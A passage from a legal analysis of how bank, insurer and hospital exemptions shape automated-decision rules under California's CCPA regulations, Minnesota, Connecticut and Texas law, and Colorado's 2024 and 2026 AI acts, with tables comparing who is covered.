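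The CPPA also deleted the draft's duty to notify people of adverse significant decisions, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. A Californian who is turned down therefore has to know to ask for an explanation, whereas ECOA requires lenders to send a refusal notice without being asked.

### A loan decision that uses only exempt data

If the refused car-loan applicant lived in California, they would get none of the new rights, even though the decision meets both parts of the test. The scoring software is ADMT because no employee read the file, and the regulations list financial and lending services among the significant decisions. But Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* (2025) explains that the privacy act does not apply to personal information subject to GLBA, so the regulations do not apply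 to lending decisions based on it. The credit report is exempt under the separate FCRA clause.

The agency's own documents support this reading. The agency removed cross-references to the act's data-level exemptions from the draft's definition of a significant decision, explaining that they were unnecessary because the act was already clear. In *FSOR Appendix B*, its replies to public comments, the CPPA states that all of the act's exemptions apply to the regulations and that it cannot adopt rules inconsistent with the act. A regulator that wanted to cover consumer lending would need the legislature to change the exemption.

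Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, instead treats a financial technology company that scores student-loan applicants on family finances and education as a covered business. Which firm is right may depend on where the data come from. Whatever applicants put on a loan form is GLBA information, even if it concerns their schooling, so Wyrick Robbins has the better argument if the company relies on the form. Lowenstein Sandler's example could be right if the company does not itself provide a financial product, or if it uses data with no connection to one.

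Some lending remains covered. GLBA protects people who obtain financial products mainly for personal, family or household purposes. A self-employed decorator who applies for a loan to buy a work van falls outside that protection, and the CPPA says significant decisions include those about sole proprietorships. The decorator could therefore be entitled to a notice and an explanation, except about the credit report, while a neighbour borrowing for a family car is not. In Minnesota the decorator would have no such right, because the state's definition of a consumer also excludes people acting in a commercial context.

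The same exemption limits the risk assessments that the regulations require. A business must assess the risks before it uses ADMT for a significant decision or processes personal information to train ADMT for one. A bank that trains its credit model only on GLBA data does not have to assess the risks of that training, because the act does not apply to that data.

### When exempt and other data are mixed

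Scoring models often use data from several sources. CIPL (2025), an industry-backed think tank, asked the CPPA to clarify how the new duties would work with the GLBA exemptions. The agency replied that the act was "reasonably clear" about which businesses and data it covers, but gave no rule for a decision that uses both exempt and covered data.

The question may seldom matter for consumer lenders, because outside data that a bank buys to assess an application probably becomes exempt too. The exemption is less certain if the bank built a general score from browsing records before the person applied and then used it in the decision.

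Mixing exempt and non-exempt data matters more for landlords and employers, because the FCRA exemption covers an activity, not everything in a file. A property company might use software to rank applicants based on a tenant-screening report, the application form and its own record of past complaints. The FCRA regulates the use of the report, but it does not regulate the company's own records in the same way. The software therefore processes some personal information that the privacy law covers, so it appears to meet the definition of ADMT.

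The company could split some of its duties between the two kinds of data, for example by explaining how the software used the form and the complaints but leaving out the report. It cannot split an opt-out, because the software either ranks the applicant or does not. It would have to honour the opt-out for the whole decision, offer a human appeal instead, or argue that the report takes the whole decision outside the act. Wyrick Robbins observes that the FCRA applies "at a minimum" to consumer reports and their evaluation in lending, housing and employment, which leaves that argument open.

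According to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the November 2024 draft defined significant decisions as those using non-exempt information. This could mean any decision with at least one non-exempt input, or only decisions that rest mainly on such inputs. The final text omits the phrase and does not replace it.

Minnesota's privacy law has rules for mixed data that favour non-bank lenders. It excludes information that "originated from, or intermingled with" GLBA data if a non-bank financial institution treats it as GLBA requires. The equivalent clause for hospitals is stricter, because the information must both originate from health records and be indistinguishable from them. A non-bank lender could therefore add bought data to its loan files, handle all of it to GLBA standards, and have a good claim that the profiling rights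 don't apply to any of it.

### Jobs, insurance and health care

Whether a privacy law's automated-decision rules apply to a bank's hiring software depends on the form of the law's exemptions. California's privacy act covers job applicants and employees, and data about a job applicant is not GLBA data. The bank must therefore notify Californian applicants if its software rejects people on its own, and explain the result on request, although it may not have to offer an opt-out. An applicant in Minnesota has no profiling right because that state's law excludes both the bank and the applicant's data.

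Outside its privacy law, California has also begun to regulate automated decisions about workers. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 947 on 30 September. The bill proposed to amend the Labor Code so that employers could not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. The privacy act's exemption for GLBA data would not carry over, because the act's scope clause does not govern the Labor Code.

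California's regulator added the insurance exclusion itself. Its draft listed insurance as a significant decision, but the agency deleted it "to simplify implementation" for the time being, then rejected requests to restore it. The privacy act already excluded information subject to the state's Insurance Code, so the deletion may have removed few decisions that were covered before. However, the exclusion for automated decisions is now wider than the one for data, because the privacy act can apply to an insurer's use of data outside the Insurance Code, but the ADMT rules don't apply to its decisions to refuse cover.

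Wyrick Robbins finds that the exemptions for HIPAA and state medical-privacy data exclude many of the health care decisions that the regulations list. Minnesota also excludes patient information. The table shows the likely position in each state when software decides alone and the company is large enough to be covered.

| Decision | Minnesota | California |
|---|---|---|
| A bank refuses a consumer loan | Outside: the bank is exempt | Outside: the data are exempt |
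| A non-bank lender refuses a consumer loan | Mostly outside: the data, and data mixed with them, are exempt | Mostly outside: the data are exempt |
| An insurer refuses cover | Outside: the insurer is exempt | Outside: not a significant decision |
| A bank rejects a job applicant | Outside: the bank and the applicant's data are exempt | Covered, except for the use of background reports |
| A landlord refuses a tenant | Covered, except for the use of tenant reports | Covered, except for the use of tenant reports |
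| A hospital refuses treatment using patient records | Outside: the data are exempt | Outside: the data are exempt |

The landlord row is likely to help more people in California, where the law can cover a company based on revenue alone. Foley puts the threshold at $26.625 million a year.

### Does a narrower exemption widen the rule?

Connecticut's 2025 amendments narrowed the GLBA exemption and widened profiling rights together. According to CompliancePoint's *The Connecticut Privacy Law 2025 Enforcement Report*, the opt-out now extends to profiling by any automated processing, and residents can contest the result of profiling decisions. The original act limited the opt-out to "solely automated" decisions, so a company could avoid it by having an employee take part, which should now be harder.

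When a state extends its privacy law to new companies, the automated-decision rule in that law also covers them. Payday lenders and car dealerships came under the profiling rights this way, without any clause about algorithms. A state could therefore widen the rule's reach without debating AI.

This adds far fewer decisions than companies. Banks and insurers are still exempt, as are the loan files that a payday lender uses to approve or refuse people. The data newly covered by the act are mostly website records and marketing lists, which companies rarely use alone to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Hiring decisions are still not covered.

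The change should matter most for companies that lend as a sideline. A private training company that lends some students money for fees can be a financial institution under GLBA, in which case Connecticut's old clause would have exempted the whole company, including any software that scored applications for admission. The new clause exempts only the loan data, so the profiling rights should apply to the admissions software unless the state's exemptions for education records or institutions cover it.

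For profiling rights to cover ordinary loan decisions, a legislature would have to narrow the data-level exemption, at least for those rights. It could keep GLBA data exempt from access and deletion requests but not from the right to question a decision. California, Connecticut and Minnesota have not done so.

The amendments also require companies, apart from the rules on decisions, to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. This duty has the same limits as the profiling rights. A bank is exempt, but a payday lender must disclose that it trains a model on messages from website visitors who never applied for a loan. If it trained the model only on borrowers' files, it could argue that it had nothing to disclose, since the act does not apply to that data.

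Colorado has automated-decision rules in both its privacy act and a separate AI act. A Denver borrower who is refused a loan has no right under the privacy act to opt out of the bank's scoring, because the right to opt out of profiling is subject to that act's exemption for financial institutions. The AI act, however, will give the same borrower a right to be told about the scoring once it is in force.

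## Conditional exemptions in the first stand-alone AI laws

Colorado's 2024 and Texas's 2025 stand-alone AI laws relied mainly on conditional exemptions, which treat a firm as complying with the AI law because it is subject to another law.

Unlike an entity-level exemption, which depends only on what the firm is, a conditional exemption also depends on a second law, so the clause's description of that law matters a great deal.

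If an exemption clause names a particular statute, a firm can easily find out whether that statute applies to it. If the clause instead describes how strict the other law must be, someone has to compare that law with the AI law before the firm knows whether it is exempt. Some clauses require the firm to obey the other law, while others only require the firm to be subject to it, so a firm can break that law and remain exempt. Clauses also differ in whether they exempt the firm from the whole AI law or only part of it.

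An exemption's wording largely determines whether it leaves a gap in protection. If the exemption applies only when another law is at least as strict, the exempt firm still owes people comparable duties. But people may lose protections under an exemption that simply names another law, if that law does not provide them.

A conditional exemption can also lapse without any action by the state legislature. If a bank qualified because of federal guidance and the agency withdrew it, the bank would come under the state law. Withdrawals can be sudden, as with the CFPB's mass withdrawal of guidance in May 2025.

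### What Colorado's 2024 act required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205*, signed on 17 May 2024, regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Deployers, apart from some small ones, also had to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of each system every year.

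If such a system contributed to a refusal, the deployer had to give the person the principal reasons, including how far the system contributed and what data it used. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The industry exemptions therefore determined whether people dealing with banks, insurers and hospitals would get these rights.

Manatt's *CO Enacts “High-Risk” AI Law Regulating Deployers and Developers* reports that the legislature delayed the act's start from February to June 2026. The legislature then replaced the act. Nobody had to apply the industry clauses, so their meaning has to come from the text and lawyers' readings of it.

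### Banks and credit unions

The bank clause covered banks, credit unions, and their affiliates and subsidiaries. Such a firm was "in full compliance" with the act if a prudential regulator (an agency that supervises the soundness of banks) examined it under published guidance or regulations on the use of high-risk AI systems. The guidance or regulations had to impose requirements "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" those of the act, and had to require the firm to audit its high-risk systems regularly for compliance with anti-discrimination law and to mitigate any algorithmic discrimination.

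The test was demanding. A bank that refused a car loan might have pointed to Regulation B, whose official commentary covers scoring systems. But Regulation B entitles the applicant to reasons, not to an appeal to a person, and it does not require a yearly assessment of the scoring software, so it would fail a duty-by-duty comparison with the act. The bank could have replied that the two sets of rules should be compared as a whole, so that close supervision of its models made up for the missing appeal. The act did not specify which comparison to use. It also referred to guidance that "imposes" requirements, although agency guidance does not ordinarily bind firms.

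Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* calls the exemption "murky" and names no guidance that met the test. Orrick notes that the exemption would have helped only banks subject to guidance or regulations equivalent to the act. The uncertainty would have hurt banks because the act required a firm relying on an exemption to prove that it qualified. The attorney general could write rules to implement the act, but the exemptions were not among the topics listed for those rules. A cautious bank would probably have prepared to comply.

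This clause was much narrower than the exemption in Colorado's privacy act, which covers all financial institutions under GLBA and has no equivalence test. Cooley points out that the AI act had neither an entity-level nor a data-level exemption for GLBA. A payday lender in Colorado is therefore exempt from the privacy act, but the AI act would have required it to give a refused borrower reasons and an appeal.

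Mortgage lenders had a better exemption in another clause. The act did not apply to a firm "insofar as" it used a high-risk system that a federal agency, or a company under the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had approved or developed. That agency supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders. If a lender scored an application with software that one of them had developed, the act did not cover that use, even if the lender was not a bank. This part of the clause also did not require the company's own rules to match the act. A refused home buyer would still have received reasons under ECOA but would have lost the act's right to appeal.

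### Insurers

An insurer was in full compliance if it was subject to section 10-3-1104.9 of the Colorado statutes and any rules the insurance commissioner adopted under it. That section came from the 2021 Senate Bill 21-169. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023), the law targets insurers' use of predictive models and outside consumer data that results in unfair discrimination against protected classes. It also instructs the state's Division of Insurance to write more detailed rules.

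Unlike a bank, an insurer did not have to show that its other obligations were as strict as the AI act, or even that it obeyed them. The exemption was still easier to justify than the usual GLBA exemption, because the 2021 law and the AI act both address discrimination by algorithms. It may have left little or no gap in protection against such discrimination. But a person whom an insurer refused would have lost the AI act's rights to an explanation and an appeal unless the insurance rules provided something similar, and the exemption applied whether or not they did. The FCRA would still have required a notice if the insurer had relied on a consumer report.

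The insurer clause also reached beyond insurance. It treated the insurers it covered as complying with the whole act, including its rules on hiring, although the 2021 law concerns insurance practices. A job applicant screened out by an insurer's software would apparently have had no rights under the AI act. The insurer clause made no exception for decisions about employment or housing, although the legislature included one in another clause, which exempted work under contracts with the Department of Defense, the Department of Commerce and NASA.

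Colorado's clause also covered software companies, treating the developer of an AI system "used by an insurer" as compliant if the insurer was subject to the insurance statute. Under a literal reading, a company that sold screening software to one insurer and hundreds of landlords complied with the act for all of them. Entity-level HIPAA exemptions in privacy law raise the same problem for a technology company with a single hospital customer. A court might have limited Colorado's clause to the system that the insurer used, but the text did not include that limit.

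### Hospitals and other covered entities

The act did not apply to a HIPAA covered entity providing health-care recommendations if an AI system generated the recommendations, a health-care provider had to take action to implement them, and they were "not considered to be high risk". The clause did not mention business associates.

The last condition left the clause with almost no effect. Almost all of the act's duties applied only to high-risk systems, so if "high risk" had its defined meaning, the clause excused hospitals from duties that already did not apply to them. One duty applied more widely, requiring firms that offered an AI system meant to interact with consumers to disclose that it was AI, unless this was obvious. The clause could have excused a hospital from that disclosure for, say, an online assistant that suggested a routine vaccination for a nurse to approve, but it is hard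 to find anything else that it removed.

Mintz's *Colorado AI Systems Regulation* interprets the clause this narrowly and suggests that note-taking, billing and appointment scheduling might qualify. Even that list was uncertain, since Foley & Lardner's *The Colorado AI Act* (2025) advises health-care providers to review billing and scheduling tools for bias under the act and does not mention a HIPAA exemption.

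Other lawyers described a much larger exemption, leaving out the condition about high risk. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Artificial Intelligence Act Impact on Healthcare Decisions* (2025) describes covered entities as exempt if a provider has to act to implement the AI's recommendation. Snell & Wilmer's *Preparing for the Convergence of SB 24-205, HB 26-1139, and HB 26-1195* describes an exemption for recommendations on which a provider must exercise independent clinical judgment.

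The choice between the two readings matters for ordinary clinical software. Suppose a hospital's software ranks patients waiting to see a specialist, and a nurse confirms the order. The system would probably be high-risk, because the act covered any AI output that assisted in a decision and could alter its outcome. Under the narrow reading, the hospital would have to tell patients about the software and offer an appeal to those it disadvantaged. The broad reading would exempt the hospital from both duties because a nurse was involved.

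The broad reading has some support. The clause does not use the act's defined term, "high-risk artificial intelligence system", and it applies the words "high risk" to recommendations instead of systems. In *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024) find it unclear whether the phrase has the defined meaning or refers to another category. Courts also tend to avoid interpretations that leave a clause with almost no effect.

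However, the act contained no second definition of high risk. Clinicians act on most clinical recommendations, so the broad reading would have exempted much of medical AI from a law that expressly covered health care decisions. The narrow reading fits the act as a whole better, even though it leaves the clause with almost no effect.

The clause on federally approved systems excused firms only "insofar as" they used those systems, but the HIPAA clause omitted these words. Read literally, it also exempted a hospital that provided one low-risk recommendation from the entire act, even for its hiring software. A court would probably have rejected this extreme reading, but the drafting helps to explain why Manatt could not tell whether the exemption was a "very broad or a quite narrow" one.

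### Exemptions for medical products

The more useful exemption for hospitals applied insofar as they used a high-risk system that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, authorised or cleared. Mintz reports that the FDA had authorised 882 medical devices with AI or machine learning by 13 May 2024. Hospitals did not have to show that FDA review matched the act's duties. That review concerns whether a device is safe and effective, and does not give patients an appeal against decisions about their care. The exemption could therefore leave a gap in patients' protection, but only for decisions that such a system influenced.

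The act also exempted systems that met federal standards for health information technology, but only if those standards were substantially equivalent to the act's requirements or stricter. Mintz and Snell & Wilmer both describe the exemption without this condition, which makes it look wider than it was.

For impact assessments, the act had a more precise exemption that was open to every industry. If a firm had already assessed a system to comply with another law, that assessment counted, provided it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. The firm was excused from one duty because it had done comparable work, and the person kept the rights to notice, reasons and an appeal. Such an exemption is much less likely to leave a gap than one that excuses the firm from every duty.

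### How the industry clauses entered the Colorado bill

The bill introduced in the Colorado General Assembly in April 2024 had only one clause for a regulated industry, which exempted FDA-approved AI systems if firms developed and used them in accordance with federal law. Legislators added the clauses for banks, insurers and covered entities in the few weeks before they passed the bill on 8 May.

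According to Rice and colleagues, Senator Robert Rodriguez was a primary sponsor of both the AI act and the state's privacy act, and the AI act's general exceptions, such as those for legal claims and security incidents, largely match exceptions in the privacy act. The drafters thus reused the privacy act's general exceptions but initially left out its exemptions for financial institutions and patient data. This is some evidence that privacy exemptions do not carry over automatically, but it is not strong, because the drafters were also following a Connecticut bill. The later amendments added exemptions for finance and health care, two of the industries usually exempted, in a different and mostly narrower form.

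These clauses lasted two years. Colorado's 2026 rewrite dropped the clause for banks and made the insurers' exemption depend on compliance with the insurance statute, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. It also gave covered entities a broader exemption with its own notice duties, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026).

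### Texas bans intentional discrimination

Rice and colleagues report that when Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's 2024 act, he urged legislators to make it focus on intentional discrimination. Texas took that approach a year later in the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (House Bill 149), which became law on 22 June 2025. Section 552.056 bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group under a rule that looks neutral, is not enough on its own to prove intent. The act does not require private firms to explain their decisions or hear appeals.

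The Texas ban does not apply to an insurer "for purposes of providing insurance services" if the insurer is subject to statutes on unfair discrimination, unfair competition or deceptive practices in insurance. As in Colorado, the insurer only has to be subject to those statutes, but the Texas exemption does not cover the insurer's hiring software.

The Texas definition of an insurance entity includes the developer of any AI system that an insurer uses. But the condition about insurance statutes applies to whichever entity claims the exemption, and those statutes may not bind a software company. Developers may therefore get less from the exemption than the definition suggests. In Colorado, it was enough that the statutes bound the developer's customer. Section 552.002 of the Texas law gives insurers some further protection by preventing the chapter from giving any agency other than the Department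 of Insurance authority over the business of insurance.

Under the bank clause, a federally insured financial institution complies with the ban if it "complies with all federal and state banking laws and regulations". On its face, this is stricter than the insurer clause, because a bank that broke any banking rule, even one about bookkeeping, would lose the exemption.

The clause's effect depends on what counts as a banking law. If the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does, a bank that used software to discriminate intentionally among loan applicants would be breaking a banking law, so the clause would not protect it from the Texas ban. If ECOA doesn't count, because it applies to all lenders, the clause would treat the bank as complying with the ban, although the bank would remain liable under ECOA. Employment discrimination law is not banking law, so a bank with biased hiring software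 could probably rely on the clause, and a rejected applicant would have to rely on employment law.

### Voiceprints and health information

House Bill 149 also contains data-level exemptions. It amends an older Texas law that requires firms to inform people and get their consent before capturing biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, for a commercial purpose. That law exempts voiceprint data that a financial institution or its affiliate retains. A bank can therefore recognise telephone customers by voice without consent under this law, but the exemption does not cover their fingerprints or faces.

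The voiceprint exemption uses GLBA's definition of a financial institution, which can include payday lenders and car dealerships. The exemption from the discrimination ban uses the narrower category of federally insured institutions. The act thus has a privacy-style exemption where it amends a law on personal data, and a narrower conditional exemption where it creates a new rule on AI.

The other data-level clause excludes information collected for treatment, payment or health-care operations under HIPAA from the act's definition of biometric data. This has little effect on hospitals because the definition is used in a rule that restricts government bodies from using AI to identify people by their biometric data without consent. Private hospitals are not government bodies, and the act's definition of a governmental entity also leaves out public hospital districts and universities.

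### How much the Texas exemptions remove

An exemption from the Texas ban removes little protection, because the ban covers only discrimination that already violates state or federal law, and an exempt bank or insurer is still liable under that law. If an exempt bank refuses a Texan a car loan, the applicant still has a right to specific reasons under ECOA. House Bill 149 does not entitle applicants at any private lender to a notice about the software or a human review, so the exemption does not deprive them of either.

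The applicant does lose one possible enforcer, the attorney general, who can seek $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the firm could have cured and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not. But the attorney general must first give the firm 60 days to fix the problem, and the act presumes that the firm used reasonable care. People cannot sue under the act themselves. Proof of intent is also likely to be rare where a model learned a pattern from past data and nobody chose to discriminate.

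The Texas ban may add most to the legal duties of developers. Laws on lending, hiring and housing discrimination mainly bind the lender, employer or landlord, but the ban also binds a company that builds a system intending it to discriminate. If the exemption for insurers also protects their software suppliers, it could remove a duty that no other law clearly imposes.

In Colorado, an equally short clause would have removed the rights to reasons, correction and appeal. A chart marking banks as exempt in both states would therefore make the two look similar, although the consequences for a refused borrower are very different.

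### Comparison with the two states' privacy laws

Both states' privacy laws exempt GLBA financial institutions, including insurers, but only the Texas law also exempts hospitals as organisations.

| | Colorado privacy act | Colorado AI act of 2024 | Texas privacy act | Texas discrimination ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Exempt | Exempt if examined under equivalent guidance or regulations | Exempt | Exempt if it obeys all banking laws |
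| Non-bank lender | Exempt | Covered, except for some mortgage software | Exempt | Covered |
| Insurer | Exempt | Exempt if subject to the insurance algorithm statute | Exempt | Exempt for insurance services if subject to insurance conduct statutes |
| Hospital | Patient data exempt | Covered, except for approved products and some low-risk recommendations | Exempt | Covered |

The AI laws singled out some of the same industries as the privacy laws, but their exemptions took a different form. Both AI laws gave banks and insurers special treatment. Non-bank lenders, which benefit from the broad GLBA exemption in both privacy laws, lost most of that advantage under the AI laws.

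The prediction fails most clearly for hospitals. Texas has the broader privacy exemption for them but does not exempt them from its discrimination ban. It also requires health care providers that use AI in a patient's treatment to disclose this by the date treatment starts, except in an emergency. The wording refers back to a disclosure that government agencies must make, so it is unclear whether private hospitals have to comply.

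This is weak evidence against the state version of the prediction, because the Texas ban requires so little. Hospitals that already had to obey discrimination law had little reason to seek an exemption from a ban on breaking it intentionally. A stronger test would be a state with a broad privacy exemption for hospitals and an AI law with duties as heavy as those in Colorado's 2024 act.

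## Colorado's rewrite of 2026

Colorado has twice written industry exemptions into a law on consequential decisions, first in 2024 and again in 2026. Its privacy act had the same exemptions for banks and patient data both times. Senate Bill 26-189, which Governor Polis signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It drops the 2024 law's exemption for banks, narrows the one for insurers and widens the one for hospitals.

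Two law firm accounts of the rewrite disagree about its exemptions, and each is right about part of the act. The Mondaq article reported that the legislature had eliminated the exemptions for federally regulated entities. Holland & Knight (2026) instead lists new accommodations for HIPAA entities, insurers, creditors, schools and medical devices, which it calls "absent or underdeveloped" in the 2024 act. The text of the Colorado General Assembly's bill settles most of the disagreement.

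### The duties that remain

The act covers software that "materially influences" decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. A deployer must give notice before using the software. A prominent public notice is enough, such as a link next to an application form.

After an adverse outcome, which can be a refusal or much worse terms, every deployer, including a bank, must explain the software's role, give the person a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, provide a human review. The deployer must also explain how to find out the software's name, its developer and the sources of the data. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence and may not simply defer to the software.

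Developers must give deployers documentation on the software's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. A firm has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This grace period expires in 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

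According to Davis Polk, the rewrite drops several duties in the 2024 act, including risk management programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care. The statute also no longer requires firms to give people the principal reasons for a refusal, and it requires human review where commercially reasonable rather than where technically feasible. The act relies on existing state law to address discrimination. Section 1707 confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under that law and voids contract terms that shift liability for a firm's own discrimination to its business partner. An exemption therefore relieves a firm of fewer duties than it would have under the 2024 act.

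### The lawsuit against the 2024 act

The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April that blocked enforcement during the case. Lowenstein Sandler reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the act that summer.

Weiser's assurance mattered because the rewrite did not postpone the old act. The 2024 act was due to start on 30 June 2026, and its repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027, when the new duties begin. The old duties therefore seem to have been formally in force for the second half of 2026. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) still cited a section "as enacted by SB24-205" as a source of the department's rulemaking power, which supports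 this reading. In practice, the court order and Weiser's assurance kept the 2024 act from ever operating.

Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the case was still running in October, and describes enforcement as suspended. But the order that Scace describes concerned the 2024 act, and the new duties had not yet begun. Whether the suit can delay them probably depends on whether xAI redirects its challenge to the new text, which no longer contains the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027. Davis Polk says he must finish them before the act can start, but the act's start date does not depend on them.

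### Lenders

The 2026 act has no exemption for banks. It also drops the 2024 clause that would have excluded mortgage software approved by a federal agency or developed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. A bank, a credit union and a payday lender all have the same duties when software materially influences a refusal.

GLBA appears only once in the act, in section 1708(6), which provides that the act does not require anyone to disclose customers' financial information in violation of GLBA. This resolves a possible conflict between two disclosure rules but does not exempt lenders or their data. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) points out that the act covers data that California's regulations on automated decisions exempt. The ordinary loan file is the clearest example.

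Section 1704(6) does give lenders a concession on paperwork. A creditor that sends a refusal notice under ECOA, and under the FCRA where that applies, need not send a separate Colorado notice if the federal one "also satisfies" the state's requirements. A standard ECOA letter would qualify only if the lender added a description of the software's role, a way to get more information and an explanation of the applicant's rights.

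The same subsection makes this slightly less clear by providing that the federal notice "may include a brief statement" that software was used, with instructions for learning more. A lender would have only a weak argument that it need add nothing else, because "may" permits the statement without making it sufficient, and the notice must still meet the section's other requirements.

The act also covers bank decisions that require no ECOA notice. The attorney general's first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gives the example of a bank whose software sends a customer's overdue credit card debt to collections. The bank sends no ECOA notice for that decision, so it has to send the full Colorado disclosure.

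Schools subject to FERPA, the federal law on student records, got a broader concession than lenders. They can meet the notice duties through their existing FERPA procedures. They can also use those procedures to meet the correction and review duties, provided they offer a reasonable way to request a correction and, where applicable, reconsideration.

### Insurers

Under section 1708(1), insurers and affiliates that are subject to Colorado's 2021 statute on insurance algorithms "are in compliance with this part 17 in the practice of insurance". Greenberg Traurig's summary described this exemption as depending on compliance with the 2021 statute, but the text, like the 2024 clause, only requires the insurer to be subject to it.

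The insurance exemption is narrower than its 2024 version, which also covered insurers' hiring. It now covers only the practice of insurance, and section 1708(2) keeps insurers' employment decisions subject to the act. The legislature also removed the words that protected developers of software "used by an insurer", so a company that sells scoring software to both insurers and landlords can no longer claim an exemption on the ground that insurers use its product.

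A person refused life insurance still gets none of the act's rights. The rewrite allows but does not require the insurance commissioner to adopt rules on notices and disclosures from insurers to consumers, so a comparable duty could appear later. An insurer outside the 2021 statute must give the disclosures required after an adverse outcome.

### Hospitals and other covered entities

Section 1708(3) exempts HIPAA covered entities from sections 1701 to 1706, which contain nearly all of the act's duties. The exemption's only general exception is for employment decisions. Unlike the 2024 clause, the exemption does not depend on whether a recommendation is high risk or whether a clinician acts on it.

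Covered entities include health plans, so the exemption also protects a health insurer whose software denies a claim. The exemption does not depend on the subject of the decision. The draft rules count instalment plans as a financial service, so a furniture shop that uses software to refuse a customer one would have to explain the refusal, but a hospital that did the same to a patient would not, unless the plan counted as financial assistance.

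Business associates are exempt only for "services rendered to a covered entity", so a technology company with one hospital customer is exempt only for its work for that hospital. This avoids the problem that entity-level HIPAA exemptions create in privacy law.

A health-care provider qualifies for the exemption only if it operates from a location in Colorado. A company that treats Denver patients by video from another state therefore has to follow the full act. Its patients could ask for a human review of an automated decision, which a local hospital would not have to provide.

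Hospitals still have two notice duties. They must give patients a general notice that they use "advanced technologies", including covered software, which can be part of other documents on patients' rights. If software determines whether a patient qualifies for financial assistance, the hospital must also disclose the software's role, the types of information it relied on, and how to request a correction or review. The hospital can make this a general disclosure beforehand, so a patient who is refused assistance may never receive an individual notice.

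A separate clause excludes medical devices "subject to oversight" by the Food and Drug Administration. The 2024 act's exemption required the agency to have approved, authorised or cleared the system, whereas the new wording could include low-risk devices that the agency regulates without reviewing them individually. The device clause has no exception for employment, so an employer that rejected a driver on the basis of an FDA-regulated heart monitor could argue that the act does not apply to that decision.

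### Four people under the two acts

The following cases show how the original and rewritten texts treat the same people. In each case, software materially influences a decision that goes against the person.

| Person | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant at a bank | Covered, unless regulators examined the bank under rules at least as strict as the act | Covered; the bank may combine the state disclosure with its federal notice |
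| Patient whom a hospital's software places low on a waiting list | Probably covered, unless the FDA had authorised the software; some lawyers read the hospital exemption more broadly | Outside, apart from a general notice about advanced technologies |
| Buyer of life insurance | Outside, if the insurer was subject to the 2021 statute | Outside, on the same condition |
| Job applicant at the hospital | Almost certainly covered | Expressly covered |

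The rewrite leaves the patient clearly worse off. Under the more likely reading of the 2024 act, the hospital would have had to give the patient reasons, a chance to correct errors and an appeal. From 2027, the patient may see only a sentence in a leaflet.

Loan applicants are now certain to be covered, because a bank can no longer try to prove that federal supervision is equivalent to the state act. Their rights are weaker than under the 2024 act, although ECOA makes up for the lost right to be told the reasons for an adverse decision.

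A job applicant at a hospital keeps most of the rights in the 2024 law, even though the hospital is otherwise exempt. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the act has no size threshold and applies to non-profits, so being a charity does not exempt a hospital from the hiring duties.

These results are strong evidence against the state version of the prediction, since the 2026 AI act covers banks and exempts hospitals except on employment, nearly the reverse of Colorado's privacy act. From the first AI act to the second, the treatment of banks and hospitals also changed in opposite directions while the privacy act's treatment of both stayed the same, so something other than the privacy act must explain the changes.

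The sector version holds up somewhat better, because insurers and hospitals, two industries that privacy laws usually favour, are mostly outside the AI act. The form version fails for banks, but the hospital clause resembles an entity-level privacy exemption, a kind that Colorado's own privacy act does not contain.

### Whether a bank has to correct its data

Banks may still benefit from their privacy exemption when people seek to correct their data. Section 1705 lets a person correct wrong data used in a decision "consistent with section 6-1-1306", the section of Colorado's privacy act on people's rights over their data. For this purpose, section 1705(1)(b) switches off several of the privacy act's exceptions: those that exclude job applicants and people acting in a commercial or employment context from the definition of a consumer, and those for employment records, customer data held by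 public utilities, and data held by public bodies.

The list makes sense for people such as job applicants, who have no right of correction under the privacy act but need one under the AI act, which covers hiring. However, it does not include the privacy act's exemptions for financial institutions, GLBA data, credit-reporting activity or patient information.

A bank can argue that the legislature set aside the exceptions it wanted to remove and meant to keep the others. On that reading, the applicant who was refused a car loan would get a description of the software's role and perhaps a human review, but could not require the bank to correct an error in the bank's own account records. The FCRA's right to dispute errors would not help unless the bank had reported those records to a credit bureau.

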